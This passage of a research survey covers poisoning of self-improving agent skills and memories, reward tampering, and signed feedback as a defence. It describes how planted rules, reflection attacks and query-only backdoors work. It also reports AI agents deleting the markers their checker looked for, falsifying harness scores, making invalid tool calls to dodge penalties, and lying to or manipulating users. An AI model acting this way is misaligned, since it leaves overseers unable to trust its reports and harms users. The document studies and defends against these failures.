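| With the useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 |
| With both | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 |

They call this the carrier effect, in which a useful edit gets a harmful one through validation. The planted rule itself changed the score by at most 0.005, a fifth of one question. The researchers had picked questions that the initial skill answered inconsistently, so that the useful edit would make a visible difference. The result therefore shows that the effect can occur but does not measure how often it does. A repeat with edits from a real optimisation step gave a smaller effect in the same direction, with passes rising from 5 to 9 out of 10.

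In the first row, the unchanged initial skill met the threshold three times in ten by luck. When validation relies on a single noisy evaluation, a useless edit has a new chance of passing at every step.

### Exposure is not persistence

The same attack failed on SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits workbooks. The poisoned answer was a workbook with an extra phrase in a specific cell. Koh and colleagues poisoned 20 of 80 training tasks and, in a stronger version, also 10 of 40 validation tasks. No unmodified run kept an exact rule. With the skills from the training-only version, the agent wrote the phrase into none of 120 tagged test workbooks.

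The analyst's input included the tag, the phrase and the cell address in all 144 groups of runs that contained poison. The attack was stopped by an instruction to write general rules and not to copy specific values such as cell addresses or expected answers. When the researchers allowed an exception for values that recur across several workbooks, the analyst wrote the exact rule in all three sampled groups, compared with none before.

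The edit budget was the second bottleneck. In two of the three full runs with the relaxed instruction, the analyst proposed the exact rule at every step and the ranking removed it. In the third, the proposals sometimes fit within the budget, so SkillOpt skipped the ranking and the rule entered the skill. The agent then wrote the phrase into 32 of 40 tagged workbooks and none of the 40 clean ones.

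Nobody designed either bottleneck as a defence. One stops working when the list of proposals is shorter, and the other also blocks legitimate rules that need an exact value.

A planted rule can also fail after it has entered the skill. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, studied attackers who contribute whole tasks to several skill-learning systems, and traced some failures to the moment of use. Their cases and those of Koh and colleagues give an example for each point at which a rule can be lost:

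| Stage | What happened to the rule | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The analyst mentioned the tag but dropped the attacker's unrelated code word | Koh and colleagues |
| Ranking | The edit budget removed the rule at every step | Koh and colleagues |
| Validation | Candidates with the rule never beat the current skill | Koh and colleagues |
| Retention | The skill held the exact rule midway through training and had lost the phrase by the end | Koh and colleagues |
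| Loading | The skill contained the rule, but the agent opened no skill during the test | Lin and colleagues |
| Following | The agent loaded the rule and gave only its normal answer | Lin and colleagues |

The number of poisoned items in a dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage. For the same reason, an attack's failure against one configuration is weak evidence that it will fail against another. Koh and colleagues tested one optimiser and one closed model. The complete attack succeeded in all three runs with only one pairing of tag and phrase, and those two resembled each other. An unrelated code word worked in one run with poisoned validation answers. The two benchmarks also used different settings, so the difference in their results doesn't show that spreadsheets are inherently safer.

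False reference answers can do more harm than the planted phrase, which was harmless. Lin and colleagues altered answers by a fixed procedure, such as taking the value from the next row of a table. In one system, the agent learned the procedure and applied it to new questions whenever the trigger appeared. With the trigger present, it got wrong 80% of the questions that it otherwise answered correctly. Its accuracy on clean questions was 86.2%, compared with 86.0% after clean training.

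### Poison in pooled experience

Other systems learn from records of complete runs, often without any answer key. SkillClaw collects session records from many users, uses a language model called the evolver to rewrite the shared skills, and distributes the result to everyone. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SkillClaw called PoisonedEvolution, in which an ordinary user contributes records of spreadsheet tasks with one step added and made to look like the reason the task succeeded. The researchers tested inert versions of four harmful steps: sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, switching to another source of software packages and disabling security checks.

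With 3 attacker records in a batch of 30, the harmful step appeared in the rewritten skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate varied by evolver, from 70 of 100 trials with GPT-5.4 to 100 of 100 with two other models. On Trace2Skill, which analyses records one by one before merging the lessons, the attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). In both cases, success meant that the step appeared in a skill file. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an agent would carry out the step, and they had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks on sessions and finished skills.

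Repetition mattered more than the attacker's share of the batch. One poisoned record in 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21, and three in all 25. Three records in 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25. An evolver has to ignore accidents and learn from whatever recurs, and an attacker can easily make something recur. It also mattered whether the records tied the poisoned step to the outcome. When the attacker inserted the same step at one point without that link, it succeeded in only 8 of 25 trials.

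*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes an attacker who does not even need to write a record, and only submits requests like any other user. Each request includes worked examples of an extra action to perform when a trigger is present, and asks the agent to state the rule before acting on it. The agent complies, and the system stores an authentic record of its agent explaining and following the attacker's rule. The agent still completes the original task correctly, so a filter that keeps only successful runs would not remove the record.

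On average across three benchmarks, the resulting skills performed both the task and the extra action on 45.6% of triggered tasks with SkillOpt and 51.1% with Trace2Skill. Poisoning five of the 40 runs in a batch was enough to produce a rate of 39.4% with SkillOpt. Further training on clean tasks did not remove the rule, and the rate was still between 42.2% and 46.7% after up to five updates.

Three groups have tried this attack on SpreadsheetBench using programs called SkillOpt, with very different results. Luo and colleagues measured success rates of 31.7–61.7% with four models, while Koh and colleagues found no success in 120 attempts. Lin and colleagues measured 97.3%, but they used a different program with the same name. Their version accepts any edit that does not lower the validation score, so a rule that makes no difference to clean tasks passes on its own. The version the other two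 groups used requires an improvement. The groups also used different models and counted success differently, so the acceptance test is only one possible explanation for the gap.

### Tracing a rule to its contributors

A signature on a dataset would expose a download site that had swapped the answers, but not a contributor who had supplied false answers before the publisher signed. A single signature over 400 questions also doesn't identify who wrote each one. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with finished skills, where the operator's own evolver wrote the poisoned file, so a check on the file's producer would pass. None of the studies in this section tested signed datasets.

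Recording the author of each item would let the operator count how many independent people support a proposed rule. Chen and colleagues tested this in a small pilot, using a gate that accepted a lesson only if at least three users and three distinct clusters of records supported it and no single source supplied most of the support. The gate also penalised records with very similar wording. It blocked all 25 poisoned skills that had previously succeeded and let through the one legitimate lesson they tried, which rested on five varied sessions. One legitimate case is too few to estimate how much honest learning the gate would block, and an attacker with several accounts could imitate the variety. The operator could apply the same count to answer keys, where 120 tagged questions from a single contributor would stand out.

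A record's authorship also has to stay attached when the record becomes a skill. In *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model flagged 98.5% of poisoned records as malicious but only 11.4% of the skills that one system had extracted from them. Extraction had replaced suspicious details with tidy procedural language. Harmful skills were selected in 10 of 25 test tasks, and in 8 of those 10 even after the records were deleted. If every skill listed its source records, an operator who withdrew a record could find the skills that came from it. That may still miss some copies, because *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that reproduce planted patterns in new skills, which can outlast the originals.

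Of these measures, an independent validation set has the most direct evidence, which is mixed. It removes the bonus *v*, and it kept the rule out in the run with 10 false training answers. It did not keep the rule out in the three main SearchQA runs, because no clean question had the tag.

Leave-one-edit-out validation would address the carrier effect. The operator scores the candidate once with all its edits and again without each of them in turn, and discards any edit whose removal makes no difference. With four edits and 100 validation questions, a step takes 500 runs instead of 100. Koh and colleagues propose the test as a defence but have not evaluated it. Their carrier experiment suggests that it would discard the planted rule, but it would also discard a legitimate rule about returning Christmas presents if the questions were collected in June. The planted rule's original wording improved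 ordinary answers slightly, by less than one question in 40, so an attacker might be able to write a harmful rule that passes the test.

Two systems built to improve agents' skills already evaluate edits one at a time, but neither was tested against attackers. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits an edit by comparing the old and new skill on the same query. *EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links each edit to the moments in past runs that prompted it, then reruns those moments with the edit in place. Between 20.7% and 42.5% of edits failed their first rerun, depending on the benchmark, which suggests that many lessons are wrong even without an attacker. A planted rule would probably pass, however, because it would be tested on the poisoned runs that prompted it, and its output would match the false answers.

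A better test would take questions whose answers the operator trusts, add the condition named in the edit, and compare the agent's answers with and without it. Koh and colleagues ran a similar test when they deleted the planted rule and saw the phrase disappear on 200 tagged questions, but they already knew which rule to delete. If the test were used to screen for unknown rules, it would also flag legitimate ones. For example, adding "I'm a member" to a question about returning a tent should change the camping shop's answer from 30 days to 60, and only the returns team can confirm that it should.

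## Scores that agents give themselves or can influence

The false feedback described so far came from outsiders, such as a seller or a contributor to a dataset. An agent can also be the source, either by scoring its own work or through actions that change the score somebody else gives.

The camping shop's agent could raise its score in four ways without improving its answers. If the shop has the same model grade its own replies, which is called self-judging, the model will often miss the same errors it missed while writing. If the agent can open the folder where the shop stores ratings, it can write higher ratings there. If the shop counts only conversations that end in a rating, the agent can end awkward ones before the customer rates them, so they are never counted. The agent can also influence the customers who rate it, for example by telling them what they want to hear about returning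 a tent.

An agent can learn to raise its own scores without wanting to, because training also strengthens habits that raise the score by accident. When the agent flatters customers or closes conversations early, every stored rating is still authentic.

### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such failures with a single model. An agent moves between states, which are the situations it can be in. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1 that expresses what the designers want. The agent never sees this number. It sees

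observed(*s*) = *C*ₛ(true(*s*))

where *C*ₛ is the corruption function for that state. In a sound state, *C*ₛ leaves the number unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so *C*ₛ turns any true reward there into 1. In a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race. Random noise would average out over many attempts, but this kind of error is the same each time.

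Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can cope with reward corruption in general. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function compensates, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. A strategy that does well in one world does badly in the other. So designers have to assume something about the corruption, for instance that it affects only a few states.

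A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows what that assumption can and cannot do. The shop's agent answers customers in state A and edits the ratings file in state B. Rewards can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent observes a reward of 0.5 in A and 1 in B, and it knows that at most one of the two states gives false readings.

| State with false readings | True reward in A | True reward in B | Better state |
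|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| A | 0 or 1 | 1 | B, or no difference |
| B | 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | A, or no difference |

Every row predicts the same observations. More visits to each state would produce the same two numbers, so the agent still couldn't rule out any row. If it maximises what it observes, it will keep editing the file indefinitely.

Now suppose that the agent can also receive a judgement of one state while it is in another. While it is answering customers, a supervisor who has read a transcript of the file editing gives that activity a 0. In B, where it edits files, the agent still sees a 1. The two judgements conflict, so one of the states must be giving false readings, but the agent can't yet tell which. If it then visits the developers' test laboratory and receives a 0 for file editing there too, it can conclude that the 1 is false, because at most one of the three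 judgements can be.

Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state by seeing judgements of it from more than 2*q* states, or from a single state that the designers know to be safe. The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a judgement, as they do with a broken sensor or an overwritten file. It does not cover a supervisor who misunderstands file editing, because she would give the same wrong score wherever the agent was.

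### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses what to do. It carries out one action and asks a supervisor about the other. The agent is trained only on the supervisor's approval of the action it asked about.

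Suppose that honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score, whatever it is. If the agent is scored on what it has just done, it gets 10 for tampering and 1 for work, so training favours tampering. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time gets the extra 10 half the time, whichever action is being scored. Work then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. Work is ahead by 1, as it would be if tampering did not affect scores.

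The general argument has the same form. For a question about action *k*, with true approval *d* and a distortion *c* caused by the action taken, the average update is

E[(*d* + *c*) × ∇log π(*k*)] = E[*d* × ∇log π(*k*)]

where π(*k*) is the probability of choosing *k*. The term with *c* vanishes because *c* is independent of *k* and the average of ∇log π(*k*) is zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing a block.

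| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval of single steps, because an agent trained this way tampered when it came across a block but did not go looking for one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

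The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally. The tent seller's planted praise violates this condition because it raises the score of one action, visiting the seller's page. The experiment also used approval from a network that had learned from the true reward, whereas human supervisors would be slower and less accurate.

*MONA* (2025) also focuses on single steps. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves the agent's prospects, but no credit for rewards that arrive later. The agent therefore gains nothing from spending several steps setting up a trick the overseer wouldn't understand, though it can still cheat within one step. Neither Cursor's system nor OpenClaw-RL separates the action taken from the action judged. Doing so would be awkward in a consumer product because users would have to rate edits they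 had never seen.

### Two loopholes at Cursor

Cursor's live training of Composer twice rewarded behaviour that kept failures out of the record. In the first case, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call was safer than a real attempt because it could never earn a negative reward. If success earned 1 and failure −1 (figures invented for illustration), an attempt with a probability *p* of success would earn 2*p* − 1 on average, which is less than the 0 from an invalid call whenever *p* is below one half. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately, and that they fixed the problem by counting these calls as negative examples.

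The other loophole was harder to recognise. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and make the edit. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

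Cursor's earlier model, Tab, also earns 0 when it shows nothing, but Tab is designed to have that option, and using it barely inconveniences the programmer. Composer's reward was flawed because it treated missing work as neutral even though users had asked for that work. Signing the records of users' reactions would not have helped, because the signed records would have omitted the same failures.

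Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users object when they don't get what they need. They add that the reward must capture what users want. In both of these cases it didn't, and the engineers had to find the mismatch themselves.

### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a coding agent much more control over its own evaluation. As *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) explains, the current agent attempts a coding benchmark and receives a fitness score. A diagnosis step reads the transcripts and proposes a change to the agent's code, which the agent makes itself. The process repeats with a growing set of agents, and those with higher scores are more likely to become parents of new ones.

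*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which the system's developers wanted to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. A checking program searched the logs for special markers of tool use. One version of the agent removed the code that logged those markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The checker then had nothing to detect, and this version scored highly without solving the problem. Another version made some honest progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. The developers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. They found this kind of cheating more common when the code was visible, but hiding the code evidently didn't prevent it altogether.

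In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for similar changes. A harness is the program around a model that runs its tools, tests and memory. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks one of the harness's obligations, for example by storing an accuracy of 1.0 in place of the measured one. Their auditor, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. In HyperAgents, a successor that also improves agents for work other than coding, the figure was 73.6%. The final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some of these edits were made in the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

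These percentages include incomplete records and results attributed to the wrong version, so they don't measure how often scores were faked. The auditor also makes mistakes. On edits that the researchers had planted, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If the errors were independent, a change with ten such harmless edits would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because each harmless planted edit had the same apparent purpose as a tampering one, which made the planted edits harder to judge than most. The audit is good evidence that the problem occurs and can persist, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

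More optimisation can make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to make them score better. The share of cases in which the score rose without a real improvement grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. But *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that later agents in a self-improving line cheated less than earlier ones on tasks that weren't used to select them. These results are compatible because later agents can be more honest on new work while a long search can still raise a program's score without improving the program. The second study doesn't identify which changes made the later agents cheat less.

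### Models that review their own kind

An agent that judges its own work can bias its score without access to the scoring code. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, measured this bias in a system where one agent writes scientific papers and another reviews them, both running on GPT-5.5. In a comparison run that kept the evaluator fixed, the search produced a reviewer that accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, which Iacob and colleagues call self-preference. The comparison does not control for paper quality, so part of the gap could have another cause.

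They reduced it by collecting the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and favouring new reviewers that rejected them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the human dataset and 29–31% of those by the new writing agents. It agreed with 80% of the real acceptance decisions, compared with a higher share for the more lenient reviewer. Similar acceptance rates remove an advantage that a writing agent could otherwise learn to exploit, though they don't show that the reviewer picked the right papers.

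### How reflection hides an outside source

Many agents review their recent conversations and write general rules into memory, a step called reflection. This can make a user's story look like the agent's own conclusion. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this step. The attacker is an ordinary user who describes unusual cases and adds a disaster that supposedly follows from choosing another method. In one example, the user describes trips that ended in disaster because an agent booked them without checking the weather. The agent concludes that it must always check the weather first, and later does so even for a client with an indoor business meeting.

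Wang, Lou and colleagues describe the agent's trust in a candidate rule *r* as

*T*(*r*) = τ(source) × *q*(*r*)

Here *q*(*r*) is how valid the rule's content seems, and τ is the weight given to its source, which is higher for reflections than for outside text. Suppose *q* is 0.6 and τ is 0.5 for a user's message and 0.9 for a reflection. A rule stated by the user has a trust of 0.30. If the agent writes the same rule in a reflection, its trust is 0.54, although nobody has supplied new evidence. *T* is one part of a larger score, which also rises with the number of supporting cases in view and the severity of the threatened consequence.

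In the experiments, ten such cases entered an agent's history before it reflected. With GPT-4o, the agent then applied the planted rule to 59% of mathematics questions, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tool-use tasks. A simple agent's accuracy in mathematics was 91% after ordinary reflection and 40% after the attack. More capable models were not safer. GPT-4o-mini applied the rule to only 31% of mathematics questions, while the mathematics accuracy of an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.4 fell from 99% to 29%.

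An auditing model that checked for falsehoods and harmful content cut four other attacks to below 15% but left this one at 40%. Most of the damage comes from overgeneralising, which such an auditor does not check for. But the attack was weak when the attacker's cases made up a small part of what the agent reflected on, so ordinary traffic should dilute it.

The formula is an explanation of the attack, but nobody measured τ in a real agent. In the nearest test, agents saw the raw cases without writing a summary. They followed the planted method less often, with the rate falling from 59% to 47% in mathematics, from 52% to 34% in medicine and from 72% to 65% in tool use. Reflection therefore strengthens the attack, but most of the effect remains without it.

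One remedy would be to give a reflection the lowest τ of anything it was based on, as information-flow control passes an untrusted label on to a summary. In the example above, the rule's trust would go back to 0.30. Wang, Lou and colleagues did not test this, but they tried two other defences in which the agent looks for contrary evidence before it saves a rule. Searching for a wider range of cases reduced the success rate in mathematics from 59% to 37%, and a debate between several agents reduced it to 29%.

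### Ratings from susceptible users

An agent can also change its score by changing what its raters believe. Williams and colleagues (2024) studied this in four settings: therapy, ticket booking, advice about risky choices, and political questions. A language model played the user and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst sixteenth as bad, and trained the agent on those labels over several rounds.

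Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings. In the booking task, where the booking tool always failed, the agent learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage some users in dangerous habits they wanted to keep. When only 2% of users were susceptible to this kind of manipulation, the agent learned to recognise them from hints in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else.

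This weakens the argument that a small group of odd ratings will average out in a large batch. Averaging works if the agent must treat everyone the same way. If it can tell users apart, it can learn a separate behaviour for each group, and the ratings of the other 98% don't reflect how it treats the susceptible 2%. Scores on general tests for flattery and toxic language changed little after training, because the test questions did not resemble messages from susceptible users.

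The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from lying about tickets, but the agent began to talk users out of booking instead. The agents were small open models, and a model instructed to imitate a user gave the ratings. The experiment therefore shows what such training can reward, but it doesn't measure how many real users rate this way.

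### Making self-scores usable

Developers use self-generated scores despite these problems because they are cheap and a model can grade every attempt within seconds, including work that has no automatic test. The scores can also help where good tests exist. Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to a search that already used software tests, and the resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator.

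Their system ties the reviewer to outside evidence. One frozen reviewer grades all the coding agents for a set period, while the system tests challengers on a separate set of code changes already labeled accept or reject. A challenger replaces the reviewer only if it does better on those labels, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. To allow this, each score must list the evaluators that influenced it, which gives machine-made feedback a record of its origin.

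*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems without such safeguards that rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one set of 47 contract cases, agents found old result files, copied the expected answers and scored 100%. Without file access, the same skill scored 68.1%. In another set, an optimiser padded its explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. This raised the score for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately.

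An early version promoted a prompt that contained no grading instructions. An optimiser had replaced them with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. Those default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been.

Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions left its exact agreement with the reference scores slightly lower than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the grading criteria, then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that engineers had calibrated against human ratings, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

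Wahi's later system treats the judge as an adviser and relies on checks that the agent can't influence:

- The agents that propose changes have no access to files or tools, and a separate program applies the changes.
- Fixed rules reject a change that alters the output format, adds too many examples or tells the agent to read files. The judge cannot overrule a rejection.
- The program sets some test cases aside at the start and never shows them to the agents that propose changes.
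- Each set of tests contains a canary, a case whose stored answer no honest analysis would produce. A pass on it suggests that the agent has seen the answers.

In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the fixed checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Held-out cases are useful only if there are enough of them. In the largest set, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests a real improvement. Other sets had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. Similarly, if an agent copied a random half of the answers, one canary would have a 50% chance of exposing it, while five would have about a 97% chance.

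## Signing feedback and binding it to a person and an output

An operator can use standard cryptography to check which key signed a rating, whether anyone has changed it since, whether the same rating has arrived before, and which reply it concerns. Ordinary software does these checks without interpreting the feedback's content, so a persuasive sentence on a web page can't influence the result.

### What each tool proves

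A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any amount of data into a short number called a digest. Changing one character of the data produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies a text exactly, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. Anyone can compute a digest, so an attacker who changes a rating can replace its digest too.

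A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sender and the checker share. The common version, HMAC-SHA256, computes

tag = *H*(*K*₂ ‖ *H*(*K*₁ ‖ message))

where *H* is SHA-256, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are two values derived from the key, and ‖ means joining end to end. The checker repeats the calculation and compares the tags. With only the inner hash, someone who saw a valid tag could append text to the message and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing the key. The outer hash prevents this. A matching tag shows the checker that a holder of the key approved exactly this message. But the checker holds the key too and could have made the tag, so the tag is weak evidence for anyone else.

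A digital signature removes that weakness by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't be used to make signatures, so a signature can also convince an outside auditor.

Neither a MAC nor a signature prevents replay. An attacker who records a valid thumbs-up can send it again, and the copy will also pass the check. The sender can prevent this by including a nonce, a number used only once, in each message, so that the checker can reject any nonce it has already seen. The checker also rejects messages older than a set limit, so it can delete old nonces.

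A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 40, the digest in entry 41 no longer matches, and correcting entry 41 causes the same mismatch in entry 42. Someone with full control of the log could still recompute the digests in all later entries or delete the newest entries. The operator can detect both by regularly storing the latest digest where the log's administrator cannot change it.

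### A signed feedback record

The camping shop's record of the complaint about tent returns listed an account, a reply, a channel, a time and a verdict. Nothing in it would have revealed a later change. A signed version could contain these fields:

| Field | Entry in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Rater key | Public key registered to account 7731 | Crediting the verdict to another customer |
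| Session | Conversation 9056, reply 3 | Moving it to the same words in another conversation |
| Output hash | Digest of the question and the reply | Moving it to a different reply, or editing the reply afterwards |
| Model version | The version that wrote the reply | Counting it against a newer model |
| Verdict | Thumbs down, "Members get 60 days" | Reversing or rewording it |
| Scope | This reply, and returns by members | Extending it to other customers |
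| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42 | Submitting it long afterwards |
| Nonce | A random number from the shop's server | Counting one click twice |

The customer's software puts the fields into a fixed order and format, because a different order would give a different digest. It then signs all of them together with her private key, because signing only the verdict would let an attacker attach her thumbs-down to any reply.

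The output hash covers the question as well as the answer because the same answer can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. For example, "You can return it within 30 days" is correct for a customer who isn't a member but wrong for one who is.

The scope field stops other people from widening the customer's comment, because changing "returns by members" to "all returns" would invalidate her signature. But she could write "all returns" herself, and the field doesn't give her the authority to make that change. The shop therefore has to keep its list of who may change what in software that no rater can edit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which decides whether they may have what they ask for.

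### From the click to the learner

The record could travel from the customer to the training program as follows:

1. When the agent replies, the shop's server sends the browser the output hash, the model version and a fresh nonce. It signs these as a receipt, so nobody can later rate a reply that the agent never gave.
2. The customer presses thumbs-down and types her comment. Her software recomputes the hash from the text on her screen, adds the verdict and signs the record.
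3. A gateway, which is a separate program outside the model, checks the time, the signature and the receipt. Only then does it mark the nonce as used. If it did this first, anyone could use up her nonce with a forged record.
4. The gateway looks up what this key may influence. It counts her verdict as one rating and sends her proposed rule to the returns team.
5. It enters its decision in a hash-chained log and puts the accepted rating in the training queue.
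6. The training program reads only from that queue and logs which records it used in each update.

Parts of this process already exist elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that its models return, so that its servers can confirm Claude wrote them when a customer's program sends them back. The receipt in step 1 would do the same for replies. For step 6, *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a signed hash chain covering the steps of a training run. If each link also contained the digests of the feedback used, an auditor could compare them with the gateway's log.

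The checks deal with different kinds of interference:

| Interference | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the thumbs-down to a thumbs-up | The signature no longer matches |
| A network fault sends the record twenty times | The gateway accepts one copy and refuses nineteen |
| Someone attaches the verdict to another reply | Changing the hash breaks the signature |
| Someone deletes the record from the log | The hash chain breaks |
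| Someone discards the record before it reaches the gateway | No check fails |

Numbering each rater's records would reveal most losses of the last kind. If records 14 and 16 arrive without 15, the gateway can tell that one is missing. It can't detect the loss of a rater's latest record until she sends another. If the customer presses the button twenty times, all twenty records carry the nonce that came with the reply, and the gateway accepts only the first. To let her change her verdict, the server would have to issue a new receipt with a new nonce, and the gateway would count only her latest verdict on that reply.

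In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model derives the verdict from an ordinary user message. The user's signature would cover the message but not the judge's vote. The software that runs the judge could sign the vote with its own key and include the message's digest, so that an investigator could trace the vote to the message.

Computing time isn't a serious obstacle to signing feedback. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) puts the time to check an Ed25519 signature, a common type, at less than 100 microseconds. At that speed, one processor core could check a signature for each of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests in about 11 hours.

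### A rating system that dropped the link to the task

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating AI agents on blockchains, shared public ledgers. Customers use the ratings to choose agents, not to train them. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when accepting the client's task. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* made this authorisation a signed permission that named the agent and the client, expired at a set time and limited how many ratings the client could submit.

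The deployed version has no such step. The rater's digital wallet signs the rating, and anyone except the agent's owner or operators can submit one. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all of the more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, one of the three, 93.8% of the raters had never made a payment of the type that its agents normally receive, though some may have used an agent for free or paid another way. All the ratings had valid signatures, but most records contain no evidence that the rater ever used the agent.

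Restoring the permission would tie ratings to tasks, but it would also let the rated agent's side decide who could rate it. An agent could refuse permission to customers it expected to complain, much as the camping shop's agent could end awkward conversations before the rating. The shop's server should therefore automatically issue a receipt for every reply.

### Designs that authorise actions

The closest designs for AI agents were built to decide which actions an agent may take, and each would need changes to handle feedback. Similar techniques exist for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a hash to tie a user's signed approval to the contents of a transaction, and that other researchers have added single-use enforcement to prevent replay.

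In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Each user message carries an HMAC-SHA256 tag over the user's identifier, the session, a digest of the message, a nonce and a timestamp. The gateway accepts a message only if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the current time, its tag matches and its nonce is new. Every tool call must then refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who sent it. Someone who emails the agent claiming to be the owner therefore gains no permissions by doing so.

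Kodathala tested this on nine cases from a published study of agent failures. The full system blocked all nine, while a version with the same kind of rules but no check on each message's sender blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner was allowed to do, so only the sender's identity could distinguish the impostor's request from the owner's. Kodathala wrote both versions, so this compares components, not rival products. In a live test with OpenClaw, the gateway verified a message from a user who wasn't the owner and refused the shell command that followed.

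The tag currently covers only the user's own message. For feedback, it would also have to cover the judged reply and the verdict. The gateway and each user share a key, so an operator could forge ratings from its own customers. This matters much more if the ratings determine a contractor's pay or go to a regulator than if the operator only wants to improve its agent. Kodathala recommends public-key signatures where outsiders need proof.

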